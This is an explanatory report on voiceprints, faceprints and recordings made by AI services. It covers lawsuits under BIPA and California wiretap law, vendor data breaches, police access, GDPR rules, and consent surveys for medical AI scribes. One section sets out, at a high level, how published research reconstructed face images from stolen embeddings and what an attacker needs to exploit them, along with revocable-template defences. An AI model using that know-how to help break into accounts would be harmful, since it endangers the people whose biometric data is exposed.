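Some companies are also accused of training AI on voices they found elsewhere. In 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators brought nine lawsuits in Chicago against Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used their voices without consent to develop AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). They rely partly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act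 (BIPA), which requires consent before a company collects a voiceprint. The act sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

These suits are not about requests to a smart speaker. Apple's lawyers say the plaintiffs allege only that their recordings are on the internet and give no facts to suggest that Apple used them. Meta called the claim against it incorrect. By early August, Google and Meta had both asked judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Outsiders can rarely see what went into a company's training data, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case even if they are right.

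Two other cases against Meta do concern its users, and the rulings so far have differed. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge dismissed a Californian's claim over voiceprints because the man had authorised the use of his voice data. Meta failed to get an Illinois woman's claim under BIPA thrown out. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* explains that the parties still disagree about whether Meta obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. The difference between a recording and a voiceprint could decide her case.

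### Theft

Thieves often reach a company's data through a vendor. Discord, a chat platform, used an outside customer-service company, 5CA, to review users' appeals about their age, and some of those users had sent photos of their government IDs. Discord reported in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that an intruder had compromised 5CA and that about 70,000 users might have had their ID photos exposed. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff, but not passwords or full card numbers.

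Almost every other detail is disputed. The hackers claimed to have 2.1 million ID photos, thirty times Discord's figure, and data on 5.5 million users. Discord told The Record that these numbers were wrong and part of an attempt to extort money. 5CA denied that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines. Discord is better placed than the hackers to know the count, but it has a reason to prefer a low one.

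A stolen ID photo is worse than an ordinary picture from social media because it connects a face to a legal name, a date of birth and a document number. The photos in this case were presumably no longer needed once staff had decided each appeal. Discord later tested another vendor, Persona, and said that users' information would be stored for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026). A thief who broke into a system with that limit would find a week's photos instead of years' worth.

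Governments have had the same problem with vendors. In 2019 hackers stole about 184,000 photos of travellers from Perceptics, a subcontractor on a face-recognition trial at the US border. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later found that Perceptics had copied the photos to its own network without permission, and that at least 19 of them had appeared on the dark web. The border agency didn't know about the copies, so its security could not protect them.

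Templates have leaked too. Also in 2019, researchers at the website vpnMentor found an unprotected database belonging to BioStar 2, a system that controls entry to buildings. They reported that it held the fingerprints of more than a million people, as well as face-recognition data. Suprema, which makes BioStar 2, said far fewer people were affected. The researchers showed that strangers could reach the data but did not prove that a criminal had taken it.

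### What a thief can do with a template

A stolen faceprint could remain useful for years, at least to a thief who can run the model that produced it, because the victim can't change her face as she could a password. The thief could use the faceprint to search for her in other photos, or try to turn it back into a picture.

In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) showed how to reconstruct a face image from its embedding. They ran an embedding model on many faces, then trained a second neural network on the resulting pairs to work backwards from embedding to face. They tested the reconstructions on a recognition system with a threshold that would let in one impostor in 1,000.

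The system accepted 95% of the reconstructed faces when it compared them with the photos the embeddings had come from. This rate is relevant to a thief who attacks the service he stole from, since that service still has the original template. When the system compared the faces with different photos of the same people, it accepted 58%. This rate is a better guide to the thief's chances at another service that uses the same model but enrolled the customer with a different photo.

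To carry out the attack, the thief needs the unencrypted embedding. He must also be able to run the model that made it, or a close substitute, on enough faces to train his own network, though he doesn't have to know how that model works inside. To get into an account, he must then make the service accept a generated picture as a live person in front of a camera, which many services try to prevent. The first steps would be much easier for someone who works for the service or can buy the same recognition software.

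Voiceprints raise a similar problem because some speech synthesisers can use a speaker's embedding to produce new speech in a similar voice, which could help a thief fool a bank. So whether Tangerine is right to say that nobody can recreate a voice from a voiceprint depends on which model made the voiceprint and who else can use it.

One remedy is a revocable template. The service scrambles the embedding with a secret key and stores only the result. It scrambles each new embedding with the same key and compares the scrambled versions. If someone steals the template, the service cancels it, chooses a new key and enrols the customer again.

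In the earlier example, the bank customer's stored embedding was (2, 1, 2) and her next call gave (2, 2, 1), for a similarity of 8/9. If the key is "reverse the order, then change the sign of the second number", the stored template becomes (2, −1, 2) and the new call becomes (1, −2, 2). Multiplying position by position and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both lengths are still 3, so the similarity is still 8/9 and the bank accepts her.

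After a theft, the bank might change the key to "move the first number to the end, then change the sign of the last number". Her new template is (1, 2, −2). If the thief submits the old one, (2, −1, 2), the sum is 2 − 2 − 4 = −4 and the similarity is −4/9, so the bank rejects it.

Real systems use much longer lists and more complicated scrambling, but they depend on the key in much the same way. If the thief steals the key along with the template, he can undo a reversible scramble like this one. Some methods discard information so that nobody can fully undo them, but this usually reduces accuracy. Scrambling may also leave attributes such as gender exposed, as it did in Kaushik and colleagues' tests. A revocable template would not have protected the Discord users, because the hackers took photos of their documents, from which anyone can compute a new faceprint.

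### Police and courts

A company that holds a recording may have to give it to the authorities. In the United States, police generally need a warrant from a judge to obtain a customer's stored recordings. The company can challenge the warrant, but if it loses, it must hand over whatever it has.

In November 2015, Victor Collins was found dead in a hot tub in Bentonville, Arkansas, and police asked Amazon for recordings from the homeowner's Echo. Amazon challenged the request in court, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protected both what people ask Alexa and what it replies, so police should have to show a special need for the recordings. The judge never ruled on the argument, because the homeowner, James Bates, who had been charged with murder, agreed to release them. Prosecutors dropped the charge later in 2017.

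In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to hand over two days of recordings from an Echo in a house where two women had been killed. Police could expect little more than deliberate requests and false activations, in which the device starts recording by mistake. In a case like this, a false activation might be the only recording of the crime.

US law also lets companies disclose data without a warrant in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey in July 2022 that it had given footage from its Ring doorbells to police 11 times that year without a warrant or the owner's consent. Amazon decided whether each request qualified as an emergency. That is reasonable during a kidnapping, but neither the owner nor the passers-by on the recording can object beforehand.

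Courts can also force a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, because the newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The case concerned chat logs, but a court could make a similar order about voice recordings. A promise to delete a recording within 30 days therefore usually has an unstated exception for legal orders. A company can avoid this problem only by never storing the recording, as the operators of some specially designed servers do.

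## When does the law require consent, and whose?

Whether a company needs consent to record someone, and whose consent it needs, depends largely on where the person is. Suppose a woman phones a restaurant to order dinner, and another company's software takes the order. In the EU, the restaurant needs a legal basis to record her, and usually her explicit consent if the software will recognise her voice the next time she calls. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires her written consent to a voiceprint but doesn't cover an ordinary recording. In New York, the recording is legal if the restaurant alone agrees to it. In California, everyone in the conversation has to agree, and courts haven't settled whether the software company is helping the restaurant or eavesdropping on the caller.

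| Law | What it covers | Who must agree | What a violation can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any use of an identifiable person's data | The person recorded, if the company relies on consent | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus compensation |
| BIPA | Voiceprints, faceprints and similar data | The person they describe, in writing | $1,000 or $5,000 per person |
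| US federal wiretap law | Intercepting a conversation | One participant | $10,000 or more per person |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Intercepting or recording a conversation | Every participant | At least $5,000 per violation |

### Recordings and biometric data in Europe

The GDPR applies to any recording of an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground to use such a recording, and consent is only one of six. The maker of a smart speaker can process a question about the weather because it must do so to provide the service the user asked for. Another law may require a bank to record some calls, and that requirement is also a legal ground.

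Stricter rules apply to biometric data. Under the GDPR, these are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A photograph in an online album therefore becomes a source of biometric data when software measures a face in it to recognise the person, not just because it shows a face. Likewise, a bank that records a call in case of a dispute creates biometric data when it computes a voiceprint from the recording.

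Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies from using biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies. For a bank or a device maker, the usual exception is explicit consent. The customer has to agree, in a clear statement, to the specific use of her data after learning what it involves. She must be free to refuse, so a bank that offers voice recognition should also offer a PIN or another way to log in. She must also be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it.

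These rules leave a gap for attribute inference. Software that estimates a caller's age or accent doesn't need to identify her, so it may never produce biometric data in the GDPR's sense. The company still needs a legal ground, but not necessarily her consent. But Article 9 also protects health data, and the EU's highest court has held that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A company that scored its callers for depression would therefore probably need their explicit consent, even if the scores were as unreliable as the research suggests.

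The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap, mostly with bans and notices. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned the use of biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their bodily or behavioural features, to work out an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Employees can't waive these bans by consenting.

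Emotion recognition remains legal in most other settings. A call centre generally can't use software to judge whether its own agents sound angry, but it can use the same software on its customers. Since August 2026 it has had to tell customers when it does so. Further duties, including risk management and human oversight, were due to start at the same time, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027. The difference in treatment seems to reflect unequal power, since an agent who refuses may lose her job, while a customer can often hang up. Doubts about whether the software works wouldn't explain the difference, because they apply to both groups.

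### Written consent in Illinois

BIPA covers much less than the GDPR but is stricter about consent. Before a private company collects someone's voiceprint or faceprint, it must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get her signed release, which can be electronic. The company generally needs her consent to disclose the data, and it must not sell them. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data when it has achieved its original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. The law excludes some health-care information and exempts many financial institutions, so it matters most for shops, employers and technology companies.

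BIPA also applies only to a company that controls the data. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, phone owners sued over an app that scans their saved photos, computes a template of each face and groups the pictures by person. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the templates were stored outside their own devices, or that Samsung could access, modify or use them. A company that computes templates on its own servers would find this defence much harder to use, so the ruling gives companies a reason to keep face recognition on the phone.

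People can sue under BIPA without proving that they lost money. For years the biggest uncertainty was how to count violations. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke the law again each time it scanned the same employee's fingerprint without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe $17 billion to up to 9,500 workers.

In August 2024, Illinois changed the rule so that a company commits only one violation if it repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already under way when it took effect.

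Suppose a company computes a voiceprint on every call, and 100,000 Illinois customers each call 50 times without being asked for consent. The company could owe $5 billion under the old rule, at $1,000 a call, or $100 million under the new one, at $1,000 a person. If it acted intentionally or recklessly, the maximums would be $25 billion and $500 million.

Even under the new rule, damages can be huge. Lawyers at Duane Morris discuss a suit over Alexa voiceprints that could include more than a million people in Illinois. At $1,000 each, the plaintiffs could claim over $1 billion. But Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) suggests that the appeals court's reasoning in April helps companies argue that damages are discretionary, so judges would not have to award the full amount.

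### One-party and all-party consent

US wiretap laws protect conversations whether or not anyone computes a biometric template. Federal law generally lets a person intercept or record a conversation if one participant agrees. Most states, including Texas and New York, follow the same rule, but federal law does not override stricter state laws, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains. California's law is among the strictest.

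Under one-party consent laws, a customer-service agent who records a call needs only their own consent, while all-party consent laws also require the caller's. Partly for this reason, many companies play a message saying they may record the call. A caller who hears it and stays on the line has arguably consented.

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises three sections of California's Invasion of Privacy Act that come up repeatedly in suits about AI. Section 631 prohibits intercepting a communication in transit without authorisation. Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent, and Section 632.7 requires the same consent for recording certain calls on cellular or cordless phones.

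A Californian who orders a pizza on her mobile phone and is secretly recorded by the restaurant might struggle to sue under section 632, because a pizza order may not be confidential. Section 632.7 doesn't require confidentiality (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, *The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026), but it applies only to particular combinations of phones. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that it didn't cover calls to Papa John's, because the call-centre staff had answered on computers with wired internet connections. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies facing such suits, calls this a "powerful shield". To the caller it looks arbitrary, because she can't tell what equipment is at the other end.

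A claim under section 631 usually requires an outsider, because California exempts the parties to a conversation, so the pizza restaurant can't wiretap its own call but a software company might. According to Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025), damages are at least $5,000 per violation and plaintiffs don't need to prove any loss, so a lot of money can depend on whether that company counts as an outsider.

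### Is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

Two California cases frame the dispute. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. The court held that this wasn't eavesdropping, because the other speaker knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen in on her call with her ex-husband. The court held that this could be illegal, because it added an "unannounced second auditor" to the call.

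A vendor's software resembles both a tape recorder and a person listening in, and judges disagree about how to treat the vendor. Some treat it as an extension of its business customer unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Others ask whether it could use the data that way. The second test is easier for plaintiffs to meet because they rarely know what a vendor has done with their calls.

The judge in *Ambriz v. Google* chose the capability test in February 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Google transcribed and analysed their calls to companies that used its customer-service AI, without their consent. The AI can talk to callers itself or transcribe a call and suggest replies to a human agent. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), the judge reasoned that section 631 has a separate clause about using intercepted information,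 so it would be odd to require proof of use under the other clauses as well. The judge found Google's terms enough to suggest that it had the capability, because they allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission.

The capability test fits *Ribas* well, because someone who secretly listens in invades the callers' privacy even if she never repeats a word. But almost any vendor that can read a recording could also reuse it, so a loose version of the test would treat most cloud processing as wiretapping. Judges have set some limits. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Susan Illston notes that an earlier judge accepted the test but still found one complaint against the software company Salesforce not detailed enough, until the plaintiff explained how Salesforce used chats to train its AI.

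Illston adopted the same test in *Taylor*. The plaintiff had called a Domino's restaurant, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She gave her name, address and card details, allegedly without knowing that another company, ConverseNow, was handling the call. ConverseNow said on its website that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a judge in *Valencia v. Invoca* applied the test to software that allegedly spotted key phrases and detected callers' sentiment.

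None of these rulings establishes that a vendor broke the law, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The court in *Ambriz* is still deciding whether the claims can proceed, and by September 2026 both sides had filed their arguments on Google's latest request to dismiss the case. Google says its business customers told callers that outside providers would use the recordings, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that Google can't rely on other companies' policies to show that callers consented to Google's own conduct.

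### Three newer cases

*Thompson v. SoundHound* resembles the Domino's case, except that the caller heard a warning that the call would be recorded. The plaintiff alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed her order, collected her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI. She argues that the warning didn't disclose that another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes.

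Her best evidence under the capability test is SoundHound's privacy policy, which states that the company uses conversations to improve its services. Her claim under section 632.7 may be weaker, because SoundHound could argue that its servers, like the computers in the Papa John's case, are not telephones. But she sued in a California state court, which doesn't have to follow that ruling.

*Chamberlain v. Granola* is about an AI notetaker that captures the sound of online meetings from its user's own computer, so no extra participant appears on the screen. The complaint quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The plaintiff, who lives in Florida and never used Granola, alleges that it transcribed her meetings because another participant had it running.

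Granola says that it doesn't save audio, and it offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert other participants. Both are off by default (Barnes & Thornburg, *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem*, 2026). On its free and business plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out, and it acknowledges that it can't remove data from a model after training.

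Chamberlain's federal claim looks weak, because the Granola user consented and federal law normally requires only one party's consent. The law makes an exception for interceptions intended to further a crime or civil wrong, but the appeals court that covers California has required a purpose beyond the interception itself. Her California claims look stronger, at least for meetings where California law applies.

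A ruling in a case against Otter.ai, another notetaker, also helps Chamberlain. In August 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the main claims because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own products. The surviving claims include wiretapping and violations of BIPA, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the judge rejected a claim of unauthorised computer access. Chamberlain makes a similar claim. But Otter joins meetings as a visible participant and Granola does not, so Granola will find it harder to argue that people knew it was being used.

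The complaint in *Thele v. Google* failed at a much earlier stage. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and its video-calling service, Meet, and that Gemini could therefore track their private communications. In July 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because it didn't allege concrete harm, which federal courts require before they can hear a case. She said the plaintiffs "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). They also couldn't get an order against future tracking, because they could switch the features off. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

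*Thele* and *Ambriz* can be reconciled, although the *Ambriz* judge considered what Google could do and the *Thele* judge asked what it had done. The callers in *Ambriz* alleged that Google had actually transcribed their conversations, and the judge considered Google's capability only to decide whether it was an outsider. The *Thele* plaintiffs could not identify any message that Gemini had read.

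That requirement is hard for users to meet because the evidence is probably on Google's servers. It may also explain why the SoundHound plaintiff made no federal claims. Bleicher and Landis think she probably wanted to stay in state court, where the rules about harm can be less strict.

### When does a recording become a voiceprint?

BIPA protects voiceprints but doesn't define the word, as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* notes. A company with a recording and a suitable model can compute a voiceprint at any time, so a court has to decide whether having both is enough to require consent.

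That question is central to *Delgado v. Meta*, the Illinois woman's suit described earlier, over voice features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it had only recordings and had never used the plaintiff's to identify her. In a May 2026 decision made public in June, Illston, the judge in the Domino's case, refused to rule in Meta's favour without a trial. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, she wrote that the important question was not whether Meta had identified the plaintiff by her voice, because "BIPA applies if it could".

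The plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that make probable matches. It didn't matter that Meta had never asked her to enrol her voice. Illston found only that the two sides had a genuine dispute about Meta's capabilities, not that Meta had broken the law.

Illston relied on an earlier appeal, *Zellmer v. Meta*, in which the judges held that BIPA did not cover numerical "face signatures" because they could not identify anyone. Meta objects that a recording should not count as biometric merely because Meta could transform it into something else, which it says it never did. In July, Illston refused to let Meta appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

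Meta's objection has some merit. Many large companies could compute a voiceprint from a customer's call, even those that keep the call only in case of a dispute. Meta also knows who sent a voice message because the sender was logged in, which isn't the same as recognising the voice. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, so other companies can't be sure whether her reasoning applies to them. The GDPR is clearer on this point, because its definition depends on processing that has already happened. Recordings that Meta had never analysed for recognition would probably be ordinary personal data in Europe, though Meta would still need a legal ground to keep them.

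A suit over Siri could extend BIPA's written-consent requirement to speech transcription. The plaintiffs allege that Apple's software turns every request into numbers that could identify the speaker, even when it only needs the words. An Illinois court has allowed them to sue as a group, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026).

In August 2026, Walmart customers made a more conventional claim, alleging that the retailer uses AI to create a voiceprint of everyone who calls its customer-service line so that it can recognise them later. Callers allegedly hear a message that Walmart may record "this call and your voice" for purposes "including fraud prevention" (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints*). If Walmart does create voiceprints, this message is unlikely to satisfy BIPA, because callers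 sign nothing and "including" leaves the other purposes open. If it only records the calls, the plaintiffs may need Illston's broader reading of the law. Walmart does acknowledge in its privacy policy that it collects biometric information from people who contact it.

The plaintiffs in a suit filed against Zoom that September allege that its AI Companion, which transcribes and summarises meetings, tells speakers apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices. To test Zoom's software, they say, they recorded a meeting and gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom tool for developers, along with short, unlabelled voice samples they had recorded separately. They allege that Scribe matched each sample to the right person (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*).

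If the test is sound, it is better evidence than a link between a recording and an account, because the voices were the only information Scribe could use. It doesn't prove that AI Companion creates or keeps such profiles. For that, the plaintiffs rely on Zoom's reported statement that Scribe runs on the same technology as its other AI features. Zoom might argue that software can separate the speakers in one meeting without being able to recognise them in the next, but the alleged match with separate recordings would weaken that argument.

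### Consent from people without an account

The person who sets up a service can usually consent only for herself. BIPA requires a release from the person whose voiceprint or faceprint the company collects, and California requires consent from everyone in the conversation. The GDPR exempts a family that films a birthday party for its own use, but the company whose cloud service processes the video still needs a legal ground for using the guests' data.

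Meeting software often leaves consent to the host. Otter typically asks the host for permission but does not by default ask the other participants (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that it may not ask even the host if she has connected her Otter account to her meeting software. In the Zoom case, guests without accounts allegedly saw only a pop-up notice that AI Companion was on. A guest who saw it could leave, but leaving a job interview might hurt her chances of getting the job. She also couldn't tell from the pop-up whether Zoom was computing a voiceprint, and the host may not have known either.

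Later choices also tend to belong to the account holder. Granola's users can stop it from training on their meetings, but Chamberlain alleges that people without accounts cannot. Her suit therefore seeks to represent people whom Granola transcribed in other people's meetings, a group that Saladrigas and colleagues call novel for this kind of case.

All-party consent protects bystanders better than the federal rule, which requires only one participant's consent. But no US law covers every bystander. The judges in *G.T. v. Samsung* included "passersby" among the people whose face templates can stay on someone else's phone without triggering BIPA. A stranger in the background of a holiday photo therefore has no claim against Samsung under that law, even though nobody asked for her consent. Her template is at least not stored on a company's server.

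### Is strict consent worth the trouble?

The strongest reason for asking for consent first is that a mistake can be permanent. As Yelovets points out in *When a voice becomes data*, a person can't choose a new voice. People also have little chance to object later, because they may never find out what a company has done.

People routinely agree to things they haven't read. In an experiment published in 2018, the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a term that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. A phone message saying that a call is recorded is short enough to hear in full, but a woman whose internet has failed will probably accept any recording if it gets her to an engineer.

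Requiring consent can still help when customers ignore the notice. A company that must ask before taking a voiceprint has to decide whether it needs one. Lawyers also read the policies that customers skip. The SoundHound plaintiff quotes the company's privacy policy, and Delgado cited a statement by Meta that it might use voice recordings to identify people. This gives companies a reason to be vague. Samsung's policy said it "may collect" biometric data, and the judges considered this too general to support the claim against the company.

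Fixed damages can far exceed the harm. A shop that used voiceprints to stop fraud and deleted them the same day might have hurt nobody, yet it could owe $1,000 to every customer whose signature it didn't get. The threat of a billion-dollar award can also push a company to settle even when the case against it is weak, which leaves the law unclear for everyone else. European regulators can adjust a fine to the seriousness of the violation, but they need the time and the will to act, and individuals who want compensation have to show that they suffered damage.

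Fixed damages make these cases possible, because few people could prove how much a secret voiceprint had harmed them, and fewer would hire a lawyer over a few dollars. Counting violations by person seems a reasonable compromise, because $1,000 is still enough to make a company ask for consent, and the company no longer owes 50 times as much to a customer who called 50 times.

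## What changes when the recording is made in a medical consultation?

Patients tell doctors things they wouldn't tell a smart speaker, and they need to, because a doctor who doesn't know about a patient's drinking may prescribe the wrong drug. A patient who dislikes being recorded also can't easily walk out of an appointment she has waited weeks for. But an ambient scribe, which drafts the doctor's notes from the recording, takes over work many doctors hate, and the patient may benefit from that too.

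### What doctors gain, and what patients might

In the first randomised trial of ambient scribes, at the hospital group UCLA Health, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot (now part of Dragon Copilot), its rival Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports that over two months, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla's users took 41 seconds less per note than before the trial, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster. The 23-second difference would save about eight minutes over a day of 20 patients.

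Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so heavier use might save more time. Both scribes also improved burnout scores by about 7% compared with the control group, but doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and their expectations may explain some of the improvement. Doctors reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns.

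In April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published a much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of writing notes and 13 fewer minutes in the records system overall. Clinicians with a scribe saw about one extra patient every two weeks, but their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. At four of the five sites, the clinicians with a scribe had chosen to have one, so they may have been keener than average to make it work.

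Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes on notes, but only 32% of users used it that often. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies found. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring than typing while a patient describes symptoms. A second randomised trial, summarised by Consultant360, also found that a scribe reduced exhaustion, though it did not significantly increase professional fulfilment.

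Less is known about outcomes for patients, a "critical evidence gap" according to ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, the registration of a follow-up to a two-month trial. Some patients would welcome a doctor who looked up more often. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz (2025) surveyed patients in California before an AI scribe was introduced, and 23% of their comments about note-taking described a doctor who typed during the visit as impersonal or distracted.

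### What US privacy rules let a hospital share

In the United States, privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let a hospital send recordings to a vendor without the patient's separate authorisation, as long as the vendor is doing the hospital's work under a contract that limits what it can do with the data. The rules call such a vendor a "business associate", and Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, conclude that the maker of a scribe probably counts as one. Hospitals have long used billing companies and typing services in the same way, and they would struggle to function if every patient had to sign a form for each of them.

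HIPAA generally requires a patient's written authorisation before a hospital sells her data or uses it for marketing. But the rules stop applying once the details that identify her have been properly removed, so a contract can let the vendor remove them and train models on the result. Removing them is fairly easy for a blood test but much harder for a voice recording, because HIPAA's list of identifying details includes voiceprints, and anyone with a suitable model can compute one from a recording. Gerke and Simon suggest that a hospital might have to alter the patient's voice, or destroy the audio and keep only a transcript. Without the audio, a doctor who later suspects a mistake in the transcript can check it only against their own memory.

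Permission to share a recording is also different from permission to make one. HIPAA doesn't override stricter state laws, so a California hospital with a valid contract still needs the patient's agreement before it records a confidential conversation. Even in states where the doctor's own consent is enough, a recording can be illegal if it is made for an illegal purpose. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the federal wiretap law.

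Under HIPAA, patients can complain to the federal health department, which can fine the hospital, but they can't sue. This helps explain why patients who object to scribes mostly rely on state recording and medical-privacy laws.

### What happens when patients learn more

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied consent at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying out AI scribes, and surveyed 103 patients who said a doctor had already used one with them. Each patient received $30 for the hour-long questionnaire.

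| Response | Patients (of 103) |
|---|---|
| Would consent after a brief explanation | 84 (81.6%) |
| Would consent after a detailed explanation | 57 (55.3%) |
| Did not want their data shared with the vendor | 61 (59.2%) |
| Would censor themselves about mental health | 36 (35.0%) |
| Would censor themselves about sexual health | 42 (40.8%) |
| Would censor themselves about illicit activity | 53 (51.5%) |

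The detailed explanation covered the scribe's AI features, how data is stored and which companies are involved. It reduced the number who agreed by 27, about a third of those who had accepted the brief version. Because it added all these details at once, the result doesn't show which of them put people off, but the vendor's involvement is a likely candidate. Three-quarters of the patients were comfortable with their physician using a scribe, but most didn't want the company that makes it to have their data.

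Patients' comfort also depended on what the software did. Sixty-five were comfortable with it writing routine notes, 44 with it helping to plan treatment and 31 with it helping to make a diagnosis. Sixty-five also said they would behave no differently at a routine physical examination, though many of them would presumably hold back on other subjects. Eighty wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity on a recording carried legal risks. The question is reasonable, since police can get a warrant for recordings that a company holds. But a patient who hides drug use from an anaesthetist may face a greater risk from the anaesthetic than from the police.

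These percentages shouldn't be applied to patients in general. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through a commercial research app. The patients' average age was 37, and 82% had a college degree. Some questions were hypothetical, and people often behave differently from how they expect to. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to one explanation or the other. Both percentages are out of all 103 patients, so the same people apparently judged both, and some may have guessed that the extra details were supposed to worry them.

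In practice, far fewer patients refuse. Fewer than 10% declined in the UCLA trial. Lawrence and colleagues also cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health-care group, where under 0.5% refused. People may object less to a real scribe than to a description of one. But Kaiser's standard notice could be a sign or a few spoken words, and a patient who misses a sign can't refuse. The New York survey suggests that some patients who agreed would have changed their minds if they had known more.

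### Two other surveys

Leiserowitz's survey of 1,893 patients at UC Davis Health, in early 2024, is much larger. Asked how a scribe would affect their visits, 48% expected a good effect, 33% were neutral and 19% expected a bad one. Of their comments about possible problems, 39% mentioned accuracy and 15% mentioned privacy. However, the invitation described a tool resembling a phone that "listens to the conversation" and creates notes for a physician to review, without mentioning an outside company or where the recordings would go. The survey's results are therefore more comparable to those from the brief explanation in New York than to those from the detailed one. About a fifth of the people invited completed the survey, and 87% of them were over 50.

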